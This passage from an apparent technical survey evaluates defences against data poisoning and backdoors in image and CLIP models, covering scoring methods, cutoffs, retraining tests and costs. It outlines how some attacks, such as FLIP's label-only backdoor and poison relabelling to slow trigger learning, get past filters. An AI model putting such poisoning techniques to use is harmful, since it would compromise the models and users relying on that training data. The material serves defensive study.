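The scores so far depend on what an example looks like to the network. A defender can instead ask what the example does to the network. Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, a method first developed for spam filters such as SpamBayes, answers this by training twice. Let T be a small training set, z a candidate email, and A(·) the accuracy on a separate validation set after training. The impact of z is

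I(z) = A(T ∪ {z}) − A(T)

and the defender rejects z if the impact is too negative. Suppose a filter trained on T sorts 90 of 100 validation emails correctly, and adding one message stuffed with everyday words lowers this to 84. The impact is −6 percentage points, which is a good reason to leave the message out.

T has to be small because one email among 50,000 would rarely change the result for any validation message. Even with a small T, the method can miss poisoned examples that do harm only when there are many of them, because it tests each candidate separately. Chen and colleagues add that the number of training runs grows with the size of the dataset, which rules the method out for deep networks.

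Influence functions, a tool from statistics, estimate the effect of deleting an example without retraining. They ask how the best-fitting parameters would move if one example counted slightly less. Let g_z be the gradient of the loss on example z, that is, the list of slopes showing how the loss changes with each parameter. Let g_V be the gradient of the average loss on the validation set, n the number of training examples, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Deleting z changes the parameters by approximately H⁻¹g_z / n, and so changes the validation loss by approximately

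g_Vᵀ H⁻¹ g_z / n

A large negative value means that deleting z would improve the model, which makes z suspicious.

The earlier example of a class average provides a check on the formula. With 95 points averaging 0 and five poisoned points at 4, the average is 0.2. If the loss on each point is half its squared distance from the average, then H = 1 and g_z = 0.2 − 4 = −3.8 for a poisoned point. The formula predicts that deleting one poisoned point moves the average by −3.8/100 = −0.038, and the exact answer is −0.0384. The formula is harder to apply to deep networks, because their loss is not a simple bowl and H has a row and a column for each of perhaps millions of parameters, so practitioners have to approximate H.

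Poisoned points can also mask one another's effect. In this example, deleting one still leaves the average at 0.16 because the other four remain.

Neither technique is well suited to detecting backdoors. Both need validation data on which the harm is visible, and a backdoor causes no harm on ordinary inputs. Tran and colleagues raise this objection to influence functions, and Chen and colleagues raise it to methods like RONI. A defender who has already found an input containing the trigger could use it as the validation set, but would by then have discovered the attack some other way.

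### Removing examples with isolated gradients

Some defences score examples repeatedly while the network is training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) describes one designed mainly for clean-label attacks meant to make the network misclassify a single target image. For such an attack to work, training on the poisoned examples must change the network in roughly the same way as training on the target with the attacker's label, so the average gradient of the poisoned examples has to match the gradient of the mislabelled target.

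An attacker limited to small changes in each image can rarely achieve a close match. Yang and colleagues looked for the smallest group of poisoned images that could make the attack succeed. This group contained only 8% of 500 poisoned images when they trained a network from scratch. It contained about 90% of the poisoned images when they trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, because the attacker then has far fewer dimensions to match.

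These effective poisons have unusual gradients. Each starts from a different image, and during training its gradient moves away from its own class towards that of the target. After a few epochs (passes through the training set), its gradient resembles neither those of the clean examples nor those of the other poisons.

The defence looks for such isolated examples. After 10 to 30 epochs of ordinary training, it picks a set of examples in each class, called medoids, so that every other example has a gradient similar to that of at least one medoid. It then assigns each example to its nearest medoid and deletes any medoid with no other examples assigned to it. It repeats this procedure every few epochs as training continues. To save time, it compares gradients only at the input to the last layer.

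Yang and colleagues tested this on 100 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, each with 500 altered images, or 1% of the training set. The Gradient Matching attack succeeded in 45% of cases without a defence. With medoids equal to 10% of the data, it succeeded in 2.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5%. Raising the share to 30% lowered attack success to 0.7% and accuracy to 87.1%. With spectral signatures, the attack succeeded in 10% of cases and accuracy was 93.0%. With activation clustering, the figures were 11% and 90.9%. At the 10% setting, the attack therefore succeeded about a quarter as often as it did with spectral signatures, and accuracy was half a point lower.

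It did less well against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor whose training images contain no visible trigger. Attack success fell from 79% to 12%, but accuracy also fell, from 94.4% to 88.3%. Yang and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about the shape of the loss, that deleting isolated examples keeps the training loss close to what the full data would give. They do not prove any limit on the attack's success.

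### Keeping the examples that are hard to learn

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) selects examples to keep rather than searching for poisoned ones to remove. The selected examples form a coreset, a smaller set that trains a model nearly as well as the full set. Zhao and Wressnegger reason that a trigger is an easy cue, so the network soon becomes confident about the images that contain it. The network stays uncertain about many clean images for longer, and a model also learns most from these images.

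They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the network gives example x the probability p_t(c) of belonging to class c at epoch t, its entropy is

H_t(x) = −Σ_c p_t(c) log p_t(c)

With ten classes, a 99% confident prediction has an entropy of about 0.08, and one split evenly between two classes has 0.69. The defence rescales the entropies in each epoch to run from 0 to 1. It then averages them over 40 epochs, because entropies from a single epoch are too erratic and the gap between poisoned and clean examples shrinks late in training.

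The defence first trains the network normally for ten epochs, which it also uses to set the size of the coreset. In each of the next 40 epochs, the network trains on all the data, then on the more uncertain examples with deliberately vague labels, which give the labelled class a probability of 0.19 and each of the other nine 0.09. This keeps clean examples uncertain and widens the gap between them and the poisoned ones, which helps against stealthier attacks such as WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. The defence then updates each example's average entropy. After the last epoch, it keeps the examples with the highest averages and trains a network on them from scratch.

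On CIFAR-10, Zhao and Wressnegger tested their defence against eight backdoor attacks, each with 5% of the training set poisoned. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 95% of the time. With theirs, the average success rate was 1.8%, and clean accuracy was 94.4%, the same as with no defence. The coresets contained a little over half the data, and at most 0.54% of any coreset was poison. With the best of five earlier defences, the average success rate was 15.3%, and an attack called Adaptive Blend still succeeded 75% of the time. The new method cut that attack's success rate to 5.7%.

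The results held on datasets with more classes. Attack success averaged about 1.4% on a set of traffic signs with 43 classes, and stayed below 6% for every attack on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200. The method was weaker on short film reviews when the trigger was a type of sentence structure, and that attack still succeeded 12.7% of the time.

Discarding nearly half the data lowers accuracy so little partly because CIFAR-10 contains many similar images. When Zhao and Wressnegger started from a version already reduced to its most informative half, the defence kept about three-quarters of that half, and accuracy was 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points lower than with no defence.

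The paper acknowledges that the method has no theory behind it. The method depends on the network learning the trigger quickly, and an attacker can slow that learning by giving some of the poisoned images random labels. Doing this to half of them let one attack succeed 30% of the time despite the defence, though it also cut the attack's success rate without a defence to 71%.

### When training hides the poison and when it reveals it

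Most of these methods work only if the network represents poisoned examples differently from clean ones with the same label, which ordinary training does not guarantee. In Dey and Islam's test, which used no trigger, dogs relabelled as cats were almost impossible to pick out using the poisoned model's features.

Poisoned examples can also be hard to separate from clean ones when the attack uses a trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test of spectral signatures on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned without a visible trigger. The defence was given the class to examine and could flag 135 images. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes and about half in the best case, apparently because the poisoned and clean images were barely separated in feature space.

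Scoring examples during training can help. The gradient method deletes examples before the network has fully learned the attack, and coreset selection uses information from the whole of training. A defender who scores examples with only the finished network may miss signs of poisoning that were clearer earlier.

In other cases, the poison can be found only through the suspect model. Hayase and colleagues tested an attack that alters pictures of deer but keeps the label "deer". The attacker distorts the pictures to make them harder to recognise and adds a small patch to each corner, and the network learns to rely on the patches. The labels would look correct to a person and would probably pass a neighbour check on a good encoder. SPECTRE used the poisoned network's features to find every poisoned image, even when there were only 62 among 5,000 deer.

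The better model for scoring depends on the attack. False labels without a trigger are easier to find with an encoder that was never trained on the suspect data, while triggers on correctly labelled images are easier to find with a network that was trained on it. A defender who does not know which attack to expect can run both checks, but will then discard the clean examples that either one flags by mistake.

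## Deciding how much to delete, and retraining

A score ranks the examples from most to least suspicious. The defender then chooses a cutoff, deletes every example above it and trains the final model on the rest. The defender usually has to choose the cutoff without knowing how many examples are poisoned.

### Ways to turn scores into deletions

The simplest rule is to delete every example that scores above a fixed threshold. For nearest-neighbour disagreement, a threshold of 0.5 deletes an example if most of its neighbours have a different label. The same threshold can give quite different results with another score. Dey and Islam applied a threshold of 0.5 to a copy of CIFAR-10 in which an attacker had relabelled dogs as cats. It flagged 2,728 images by neighbour disagreement and only three by prototype margin.

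A top-N cut deletes the N highest-scoring examples, where N is the removal budget. Every filter deletes the same number, which makes it easy to compare scores. But somebody has to choose N. SPECTRE, for example, bases it on the number of poisoned examples.

A within-class cut deletes the same fraction of every class. It suits scores that are comparable only inside a class, such as SPECTRE's, which come from whitening each class separately. When Dey and Islam deleted the 2,728 examples with the highest SPECTRE scores in the whole dataset, 2,372 of them were outside the class that held nearly all the poison, and the cut removed only 23% of the poison. Deleting the same number from the attacked class alone would have removed about 80%. A defender who doesn't know which class was attacked has to delete from all of them, so with ten equal classes and one under attack, nine-tenths of the deletions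 come from classes that weren't attacked.

### Why most deleted examples are clean

Suppose 1% of a dataset's 50,000 examples are poisoned, and a filter deletes 95% of the poisoned examples and 5% of the clean ones. It deletes 475 of the 500 poisoned examples and 2,475 of the 49,500 clean ones, so only about 16% of what it deletes is poisoned.

In general, if p is the poison rate, r the share of poison caught and f the share of clean data flagged, the poisoned share of the deletions is

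rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

With the same r and f, poison makes up 68% of the deletions if 10% of the data is poisoned, and under 2% if 0.1% is. At a 1% poison rate, at least half the deletions are poison only if the filter flags no more than about 1% of the clean data.

The extra deletions may do little harm if the dataset is large and repetitive. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a test on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images. Deleting the most suspicious 10% and retraining from scratch removed the backdoor without much effect on clean performance. Deleting 1% was enough when the trigger was a small patch, and 5% was enough for several other kinds of trigger. The defender would not know in advance which percentage to use.

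Defences can delete data even when none of it is poisoned. *TraceGuard* removed 5–10% of the examples in poison-free datasets drawn from a single source, and 20% in one that mixed several sources. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that the share flagged can also change with the random seed. In five training runs on clean CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seed, clustering flagged 3.5% of the images in one run, 3.0% in another and none in the other three.

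### A threshold with a limit on false positives

The outlier detectors described earlier set their thresholds using trusted clean examples, so that few of those examples would be flagged. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee to this method.

Their method first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, then measures how much its predictions change when random noise is added to an image. Attackers design triggers to work reliably, so noise should change the prediction for a poisoned image less than for a clean one. The score is

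Δ(x) = (1/J) Σ_j max_c |p_c(x) − p_c(x + ε_j)|

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c, each ε_j is a fresh sample of noise, and J is the number of samples, usually three. Here a low score is suspicious.

To set the threshold, the defender scores n trusted clean images and takes the kth lowest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded up and α is the target false-positive rate. With 100 trusted images and α = 5%, k is 6, so the filter deletes every image that scores at or below the sixth-lowest trusted score.

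The guarantee holds because the score of a new clean image from the same source as the 100 trusted ones is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 6/101 chance, or 5.9%, of falling among the lowest six. Lin and colleagues give the limit as α + 1/(n + 1), which is about 6%. The 5.9% is an average over all the sets of 100 trusted images the defender might have drawn. The true rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points, so 4% or 8% would not be unusual. With 1,000 trusted images, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

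In practice, the filter often exceeded the limit. On CIFAR-10 with equal classes, it found 89% to 99% of the poison across ten attacks, but flagged more than 6% of the clean images in seven of them and 19.6% in the worst case. In a separate check, it flagged less than 6% of clean images held out from training. The difference is probably because the preliminary model was trained on the images it screens but not on the trusted ones. Models tend to be steadier on images they have seen, which would push more clean training images below the threshold. If so, the guarantee covers new images but not the training set the defender wants to clean.

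Lin and colleagues designed the method for datasets in which some classes are much larger than others. Such datasets are easier to attack, because a model already leans towards the largest class. On a highly unbalanced set of handwritten digits, 18 poisoned images were enough for attack success above 95%. To test detection, they left one CIFAR-10 class at full size and shrank the other nine. Averaged over the ten attacks, the results were:

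| Size of the largest class relative to the others | Poison found by *RPP* | Clean images flagged by *RPP* | Poison found by activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95% | 9% | 66% |
| 100 times | 71% | 13% | 15% |
| 200 times | 59% | 13% | 0.1% |

Calibrating the threshold helped. The calibrated threshold was about 0.5 on balanced data but about 0.001 when the largest class was 200 times the size of the others, so reusing the balanced threshold would have flagged nearly everything. Even with calibration, the method missed two-fifths of the poison in the most unbalanced case.

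Lin and colleagues also offer a certificate that the filter will detect any trigger above a certain size, but their proof appears to show only the converse, that any trigger the filter detects must be at least that large. They also did not retrain any models on the filtered data, so their results do not show how much of each attack would have survived.

The same kind of calibration can limit missed poison instead of false positives. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) screens image-caption pairs and uses a reference set of likely poisons to set its threshold, so that at most a chosen share of poisoned pairs, such as 5%, should pass. This works only if the remaining poison resembles the reference set, and it doesn't limit how many clean pairs the filter deletes.

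Allowing fewer false positives usually means missing more poison. With 1,000 trusted images and a permitted false-positive rate of 5%, Dey and Islam's neighbour check found 82% of the dogs-as-cats poison. With a permitted rate of 2%, it found 39%.

### Choosing the cut from the scores themselves

Without trusted data, a defender can look for a natural break in the scores. Otsu's method, originally used to separate the light and dark parts of an image, splits the scores into two groups at the threshold that maximises the variance between them. In the dogs-as-cats test, neighbour disagreement caught 96% of the poison with Otsu's threshold, compared with 68% at a threshold of 0.5. But it also deleted 5,917 images instead of 2,728, and Dey and Islam did not retrain a model after the larger deletion.

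*TraceGuard* looks for a break in the agreement between several rankings. It ranks the examples in five ways and counts how many of the rankings put each example in their top tenth. For each candidate fraction p, it compares the average count among the top p of the examples with the average among the rest. If the difference is c, it chooses the p that maximises

p(c − 2)

Suppose c is 3.9 for the top 5% of examples, 3.3 for the top 10% and 2.1 for the top 20%. The three values are 0.095, 0.13 and 0.02, so the initial cut is at 10%. The filter then refines the selection, for example by adding lower-ranked examples that share an unusual phrase with those already selected.

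The adaptive cut worked much better than a fixed budget. Across five attacks, deleting a fixed 5% left attack success between 59% and 100%, while the adaptive cut left at most 3.2%. When one attack poisoned 20% of the data, deleting 5% could not remove all the poison, and the attack still succeeded 98% of the time. The adaptive cut reduced this to 4%. However, *TraceGuard* missed that attack's poison at all four rates tested below 5%, and a better cut cannot help if the scores don't rank the poison near the top.

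### From features to a retrained model

Dey and Islam followed the whole process, from computing features and scores to deleting examples and retraining the model. Their attacker used FLIP, which plants a backdoor by changing only labels. FLIP stamps a trigger, a faint wave pattern, on some images in a copy of the data, trains models on that copy, and records how their parameters change. It then searches for labels for the original images that would make a new model's parameters change in a similar way, and changes the labels where the search most strongly favours a wrong class. The finished model responds to the trigger even though no image it was trained on contains it.

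The attack changed 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels (3%) and made a ResNet-32 classify 99.7% of trucks carrying the trigger as deer. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.6% to 89.5%.

Dey and Islam computed the same scores on four sets of features, including those from a small and a large version of DINOv2. The table reports AUPRC, a stricter measure than AUROC. It is roughly the average share of poison among the flagged examples as the cutoff moves down the ranking, and a random ranking would score 0.03. The trimmed prototype margin uses trimmed centroids.

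| Features | Neighbour disagreement, trucks as deer | Neighbour disagreement, dogs as cats | Trimmed prototype margin, trucks as deer | Trimmed prototype margin, dogs as cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| DINOv2, small | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| DINOv2, large | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Same network trained on correct labels | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

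Changing the features made far more difference than changing the score. The last row is only a control. Because the poison rate is low, neighbour disagreement on the small DINOv2's features has an AUPRC of only 0.35 for dogs as cats, despite an AUROC of 0.967.

Dey and Islam then counted how many clean images each filter would delete to catch 90% of the poison. For trucks relabelled as deer, the trimmed prototype margin deleted 69 clean images using the small DINOv2's features, while SPECTRE deleted 8,555 using the poisoned network's features. Activation clustering deleted 8,630 and spectral signatures 11,145. For dogs relabelled as cats, the prototype margin deleted 2,082 and activation clustering 23,617, while SPECTRE and spectral signatures did not catch 90% of the poison even after deleting half of every class.

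Much of SPECTRE's loss of clean images comes from deleting images in all ten classes. If the defender knew which class was under attack, SPECTRE would catch 83% of the dogs-as-cats poison and lose 1,739 clean images, roughly as good as the prototype margin. A real defender also couldn't stop at exactly 90%, because finding that point requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

For the retraining tests, Dey and Islam used deletion budgets that a defender could set. With prototype margin, they deleted as many images as neighbour disagreement flagged at the 0.5 threshold. With SPECTRE, they deleted 20% of every class. The figures are averages over three training runs.

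| Poison and defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Trucks as deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Trucks as deer, trimmed prototype margin | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dogs as cats, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dogs as cats, trimmed prototype margin | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

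With trucks and deer, the prototype filter removed the backdoor and restored most of the lost accuracy. With dogs and cats, the attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Some of those errors are ordinary confusion, since a network trained on correct labels also mistakes 6.1% of the dogs carrying the trigger for cats. After filtering, attacks meant to turn cars into trucks still succeeded 24.6% of the time, and attacks meant to turn cats into dogs succeeded 24.4% of the time.

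These three pairs are harder because some false labels match the image's neighbours, as with the 265 dogs counted earlier. There were 82 such images for cats labelled as dogs and 72 for cars labelled as trucks, but none for trucks labelled as deer. The count did not predict how much of the attack would survive, since all three harder pairs ended up near 24%. It did separate them from the easy pair, but that pair is only one of the 29, out of 90 possible, with a count of zero.

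The study covers one dataset, one network architecture, one poison rate and one working trigger. A second trigger, a small corner patch, succeeded only 32% of the time without a defence, compared with 99.9% in earlier work. Dey and Islam therefore drew no conclusions from it. The filter also benefited from DINOv2's close fit to CIFAR-10.

### When better detection does not give a safer model

Dey and Islam warn that a detection method with a higher score can still lead to a worse model. They compared the trimmed prototype margin with Confident Learning, a standard method for finding mislabelled examples, using the same DINOv2 features and deleting the same number of examples. For dogs relabelled as cats, Confident Learning had the higher AUROC (0.959 against 0.951), but after retraining, the attack succeeded 67% of the time with Confident Learning and 26% with the prototype margin.

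AUROC can mislead because it averages over the whole ranking, while the defender deletes only the top few per cent. AUPRC gives more weight to the top, and the prototype margin did score higher on it, at 0.73 to 0.35. Dey and Islam also found cases where the filter with the higher AUPRC left a slightly worse model. These cases are weaker evidence, because the gaps were only about three percentage points and attack success for dogs and cats varied by nearly that much between training runs.

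They also warn that catching more poison eventually stops helping. In a test where the attacker had chosen flips to evade the filter, filtering by one score caught 45% of them and filtering by another caught 28%, yet attack success after retraining differed by only about two points, which could be chance. But both filters missed more than half the poison, so the result does not show that raising the share caught from 90% to 99% would be pointless.

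In one of *TraceGuard*'s tests, the few poisons that the filter missed were enough to keep the attack working. The filter caught 91% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but after retraining the attack succeeded 94% of the time, slightly more than with no filter. In a separate control, deleting only the poisons that the filter had detected left attack success at 79%, while deleting every poison lowered it to 1.6%.

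*SAGE* reports the opposite pattern. Against Gradient Matching, the isolated-gradient method of Yang and colleagues found only about 60 of 500 poisons, yet attack success was 5%. *SAGE* found about 480 and also reached 5%. The matching success rates fit Yang and colleagues' finding that a small group of poisons causes most of the effect of such attacks. *SAGE* deleted about 900 images, while the isolated-gradient method deleted more than 20,000, two-fifths of the dataset. Clean accuracy fell from 94.9% with no defence to 89.9% with *SAGE* and 87.9% with the isolated-gradient method.

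How much poison a filter must catch therefore depends on the attack. The share caught is a poor guide to whether the final model is safe, and the only way to find out is to retrain.

### Who loses when clean data are deleted

Clean examples that look suspicious are often unusual. *Data Poisoning Detection*, a short guide from the Alan Turing Institute, says the technique can remove legitimate but unusual examples and make the training data less diverse. This most affects people whose data are already scarce.

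An overall false-positive rate can hide this. Suppose that 1,000 of a spam filter's 50,000 training emails are in a language few customers use, and that screening deletes 30% of those emails but only 4.5% of the others. The overall deletion rate is still about 5%. On a test set with the same mix of languages, a ten-point drop in accuracy on that language lowers average accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

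The choice of cutoff affects which classes and groups lose clean examples. Deleting 20% of every class removes ten examples from a class of 50 even if none is poisoned, and the model may have no similar examples to make up for them. A defence can also delete extra examples when its trusted set doesn't cover every class, as happened with *SAGE*, and Lin and colleagues warn that an unrepresentative calibration set can produce more false positives for underrepresented groups.

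In the base-rate example, five of every six deleted examples are not poisoned, so an organisation that treats each deletion as evidence of an attack would mostly accuse honest contributors. *TraceGuard* cautions against reading a deletion as proof of bad intent.

### Judging a filter by the retrained model

A defender cannot measure the success of an unknown attack, because the trigger or target is also unknown. The practical alternative is to plant known poison in a copy of data believed to be clean, filter it, and retrain. A useful test would do the following:

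- Set the cut without using the number of poisoned examples or the identity of the attacked class.
- Retrain from scratch several times with the same settings, and report how much the results vary.
- Report attack success, clean accuracy and the number of deletions together. On four backdoor attacks in *SAGE*'s tests, a filter called FLARE held attack success to about 10% or less, but clean accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%.
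- Delete the same number of examples at random and retrain, to check that the choice of examples matters. For one attack on *TraceGuard*, random deletion left attack success above 87%, compared with 4% for the filter.
- Train a model on the data with all the poison removed, to show the best result that deletion could achieve.
- Measure deletions and accuracy separately for each class, data source and affected group.
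- Try several poison rates, including rates below 1%, and pairs of classes that are easy to confuse.
- Run the filter on the clean copy before adding any poison, and see what it deletes.

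## What screening costs, once and repeatedly

Screening requires computing time, staff time and clean data. How much it uses over a year depends largely on which steps the defender has to repeat and how often.

| Part of the cost | When the defender pays it |
|---|---|
| Computing features with a frozen encoder | Once for the existing dataset, then once for each new batch |
| Training a first model on the suspect data, if the filter needs one | At every retraining |
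| Scoring examples and choosing a cut | For each new batch, or at every retraining if new data change the old scores |
| Training the final model on what is left | At every retraining, though the owner would pay for this without a filter too |
| Human review of flagged examples | For each new batch |
| Accuracy lost with deleted clean data | At every retraining, for as long as the examples stay out |
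| Checking inputs while the model is in use | For every query |

The last row belongs to a different defence, test-data sanitisation.

For the training data alone, the cost in the first year is roughly

C = E + R(dE + kT + S + H)

E is the time in hours needed to pass the whole dataset through a frozen encoder, and R is the number of retrainings a year. At each retraining, d is the share of the data that is new, k is the number of extra training runs the filter needs, and S and H are the hours spent on scoring and human review. T is the hours taken by one ordinary training run. The formula leaves out the final training run, which would happen anyway, and the lost accuracy, which has no natural conversion to hours.

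A filter has k = 0 if it uses a frozen encoder, and usually has E = 0 and k = 1 if it uses a model trained on the suspect data. When little of the data is new, dE is small, but kT doesn't shrink in the same way because the first model has to learn from the old and new data together.

### What one round of screening costs

Dey and Islam timed each step on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Training their ResNet-32 for 200 epochs took 3,372 seconds, the median of 99 runs.

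| Step | Seconds | Share of one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Computing features with the small DINOv2 | 277.6 | 8.2% |
| Computing features with the large DINOv2 | 1,190 | 35.3% |
| Finding each image's 20 nearest neighbours | 36.4 | 1.1% |
| Scoring by trimmed prototype margin | 0.09 | under 0.01% |
| Scoring by SPECTRE | 2.2 | 0.07% |

Scoring takes almost no time, so the filters' running times differ mainly because of where their features come from. With the small DINOv2 and the prototype margin, the encoder pass, scoring and final training took 3,650 seconds, or 1.08 training runs. SPECTRE needs an extra training run, which brought its total to 6,746 seconds, or 2.00 runs. Both totals include the final run, so screening added 8% to training time with DINOv2 and 100% with SPECTRE.

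Both totals also include the final run at full length, although a smaller dataset takes less time to train on when the number of epochs is fixed. SPECTRE deleted 20% of the images and the prototype filter about 6%, so the true totals are probably nearer 1.8 and 1.02 runs. The shorter run is hardly a saving, though, because it comes from giving up data.

These ratios come from one small study on one shared computing cluster. The encoder time was measured only once, and an earlier timing of SPECTRE's scoring gave 1.56 seconds instead of 2.2. Dey and Islam advise reading the results as ratios, not as absolute times.

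Even the ratios of screening compute to training compute depend on the model being trained. The encoder processes each image once, in a forward pass, which computes an output from an input. Training runs a forward and a backward pass on each image 200 times. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so training takes as much compute as about 600 forward passes per image. If the encoder pass takes 8.2% of that, it uses as much compute as about 49 forward passes through ResNet-32, a very small network. If the final model were as large as the encoder and also trained for 200 epochs, the encoder pass would take 1/600 of the training compute, or less than 0.2%. If that model saw each example only once, the share would be a third.

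Lin and colleagues timed *RPP* on an A100, a data-centre GPU. *RPP* needs a preliminary model, so k = 1. The last column is their time per image multiplied by the number of images.

| Dataset | Images | Training the preliminary model | Scoring one image | Scoring every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 9.6 minutes | 0.016 seconds | 13.5 minutes |
| Tiny ImageNet, 50 classes | 25,000 | 3.65 hours | 0.026 seconds | 11 minutes |
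| ImageNet10 | about 13,000 | 2.37 hours | 0.036 seconds | 8 minutes |

Lin and colleagues report that scoring one CIFAR-10 image took 0.028 seconds on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. At that rate, scoring the whole training set would take longer than training on it, which suggests that they timed images one by one. Each score needs four forward passes, one for the image and three for noisy copies, while 100 epochs of training take as much compute as about 300 forward passes per image. Scoring in large batches should therefore take only 1% or 2% as long as training.

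A defender can shorten the preliminary run, but will then miss more poison and lose more clean data. On CIFAR-10 with a simple backdoor, the model found 98.5% of the poison after the full 100 epochs and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the clean images. After 50 epochs the figures were 96.0% and 6.3%, and after 20 epochs they were 88.1% and 9.8%.

### Why testing examples one at a time is impractical

Measuring the effect of each of n candidates by retraining takes n + 1 training runs, one on all the data and one for each candidate with that candidate left out.

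Müller and colleagues object that RONI needs about 1,000 training runs for 1,000 examples, and say their own method needs two. Their method trains a model on all the data, deletes the examples whose labels have very low probability under the model, and trains again. It repeats this until it converges, so two runs is the minimum.

With 50,000 images and 3,372 seconds per run, leave-one-out testing would take more than five years on Dey and Islam's GPU. Doubling the number of examples doubles the number of runs and makes each run about twice as long, so the total time roughly quadruples. RONI avoids the longer runs by training on a small fixed set each time.

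Leaving out 100 images at a time would cut the time from five years to about 20 days, but a harmful group could still contain mostly clean images. Influence functions need less computation but are still slow on large datasets. The Alan Turing Institute warns that a thorough analysis of millions of examples can take hours to days, particularly with gradient-based methods, but gives no measurements.

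### A model retrained every week

Suppose a model takes 100 GPU-hours to train, where a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. Its owner retrains it every week, each time replacing 2% of the data with new data. Ordinary training then takes 5,200 GPU-hours a year.

A filter that needs a second training run each week adds another 5,200 GPU-hours a year. A frozen encoder adds far less. Its first pass over the existing data takes 8.2 GPU-hours, or 8.2% of a training run. Each weekly batch takes 2% of that, or 0.164 GPU-hours, which comes to about 8.5 over the year. The total is about 17 GPU-hours in the first year and 8.5 in each later year.

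Most of this saving depends on storing the features. Recomputing them for the whole dataset every week would take 426 GPU-hours a year. The small DINOv2 produces 384 numbers per image, or about 1.5 kilobytes at 32-bit precision, so the features for a million images take up only about 1.5 gigabytes.

The figure of 17 relies on Dey and Islam's ratio, which may not carry over to another model, but the conclusion does not depend much on its exact value. If the encoder pass used a third as much compute as a training run, as it would if a model of equal size saw each example once, the first year's total would still be only about 68 GPU-hours.

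Scoring new examples with last week's model would avoid the second training run. This can work for label checks, because that model has not been trained on the new labels. But it has not learned a trigger that first appears in this week's data either, so methods that look for a learned trigger would probably miss it. Screening once a month would reduce the extra training to 1,200 GPU-hours, but new data would then wait up to a month or enter the model unscreened.

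### How the cost grows with the dataset

Running an encoder over a very large collection remains manageable. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) reports that computing image features took about 24 GPU-hours for LAION-400M, which has roughly 400 million captioned images. The paper used these features to choose a varied training sample, not to find poison, but a filter could use the same kind of features. They can be computed once and reused across many experiments, so their share of the total compute falls as the amount of training rises.

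On large datasets, comparing neighbours can take longer than running the encoder. Encoding time grows in proportion to the number of images, while an exact search compares every pair, so its time grows with the square of that number. For a million images, 20 times the size of CIFAR-10, Dey and Islam's encoder pass would take about an hour and a half and the neighbour search about four hours. Approximate searches are much faster, and the prototype margin needs no neighbour search.

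Some methods score examples during training with the model's current parameters, so the scoring has to be repeated in every run. *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026) suggests how much time this might add, although its filter selects useful synthetic data and doesn't look for poison. The filter slowed training by about 6.8% on image classification and 5.7% on a large advertising system. Most of the delay came from moving data through memory and synchronising processors, and the extra arithmetic was negligible.

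*DAiSy* (2026) counts the arithmetic needed to select text while pretraining a language model with 124 million parameters. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns from a large body of general text. Scoring text once takes 19.9% of the arithmetic of a training step, but the method scores only at every fourth step, so the average is 4.97%. Refreshing the target used for scoring adds 0.59%, for a total of about 5.6%. Scoring less often would reduce the arithmetic, but the defender would be using older scores.

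Running a small classifier over the text before pretraining can cost much less than this for a large model. Processing one token, a word or piece of a word, takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter in a forward pass and six in training. If the filter has s parameters, the model has N, and both process the same text once, the filter's share of the training cost is about

2s / 6N = s / 3N

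A filter with 100 million parameters would add about 0.4% to the compute needed to train a model with 8 billion parameters, and 27% for a model with 124 million. These are estimates, not measurements, and they assume that the filter reads no more text than the model does. If the defender starts with ten times as much text and discards most of it, the filter needs ten times as much compute. Using a word list first, and passing only a tenth of the documents on to the filter, would reduce that compute about tenfold.

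### Staff time and lost data

Human review can cost more than the computing. Suppose the weekly model has a million training examples, 20,000 of them new each week, and the filter flags 5% of the new ones. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each of the 1,000 flagged examples, that takes more than eight hours a week, or about 430 hours a year, while the encoder in the same example used 17 GPU-hours. Reviewing long documents or medical scans would take much longer. The reviewer may still miss poison that looks normal.

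Some filters also need trusted examples. *RPP* uses 100 clean images, which take little work to check once, but someone has to check new ones when the incoming data change.

A defender can avoid most of the review by deleting everything the filter flags, but then loses more clean data. Dey and Islam tested a filter that deletes the images on which a trained model has the highest loss. If that model already exists, the filter seems to need almost no extra computation, and it avoids the prototype filter's encoder pass, which is equal to 8% of a training run. But to catch 90% of the poison, it had to delete 14,382 clean images (29% of the dataset) when the attacker had relabelled trucks as deer, and 29,393 (59%) when the attacker had relabelled dogs as cats.

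The accuracy lost by removing clean examples stays lost through every later retraining unless the defender restores them. If the defender stores flagged examples instead of erasing them, a better filter can recover some of them later.

### Checks on every query

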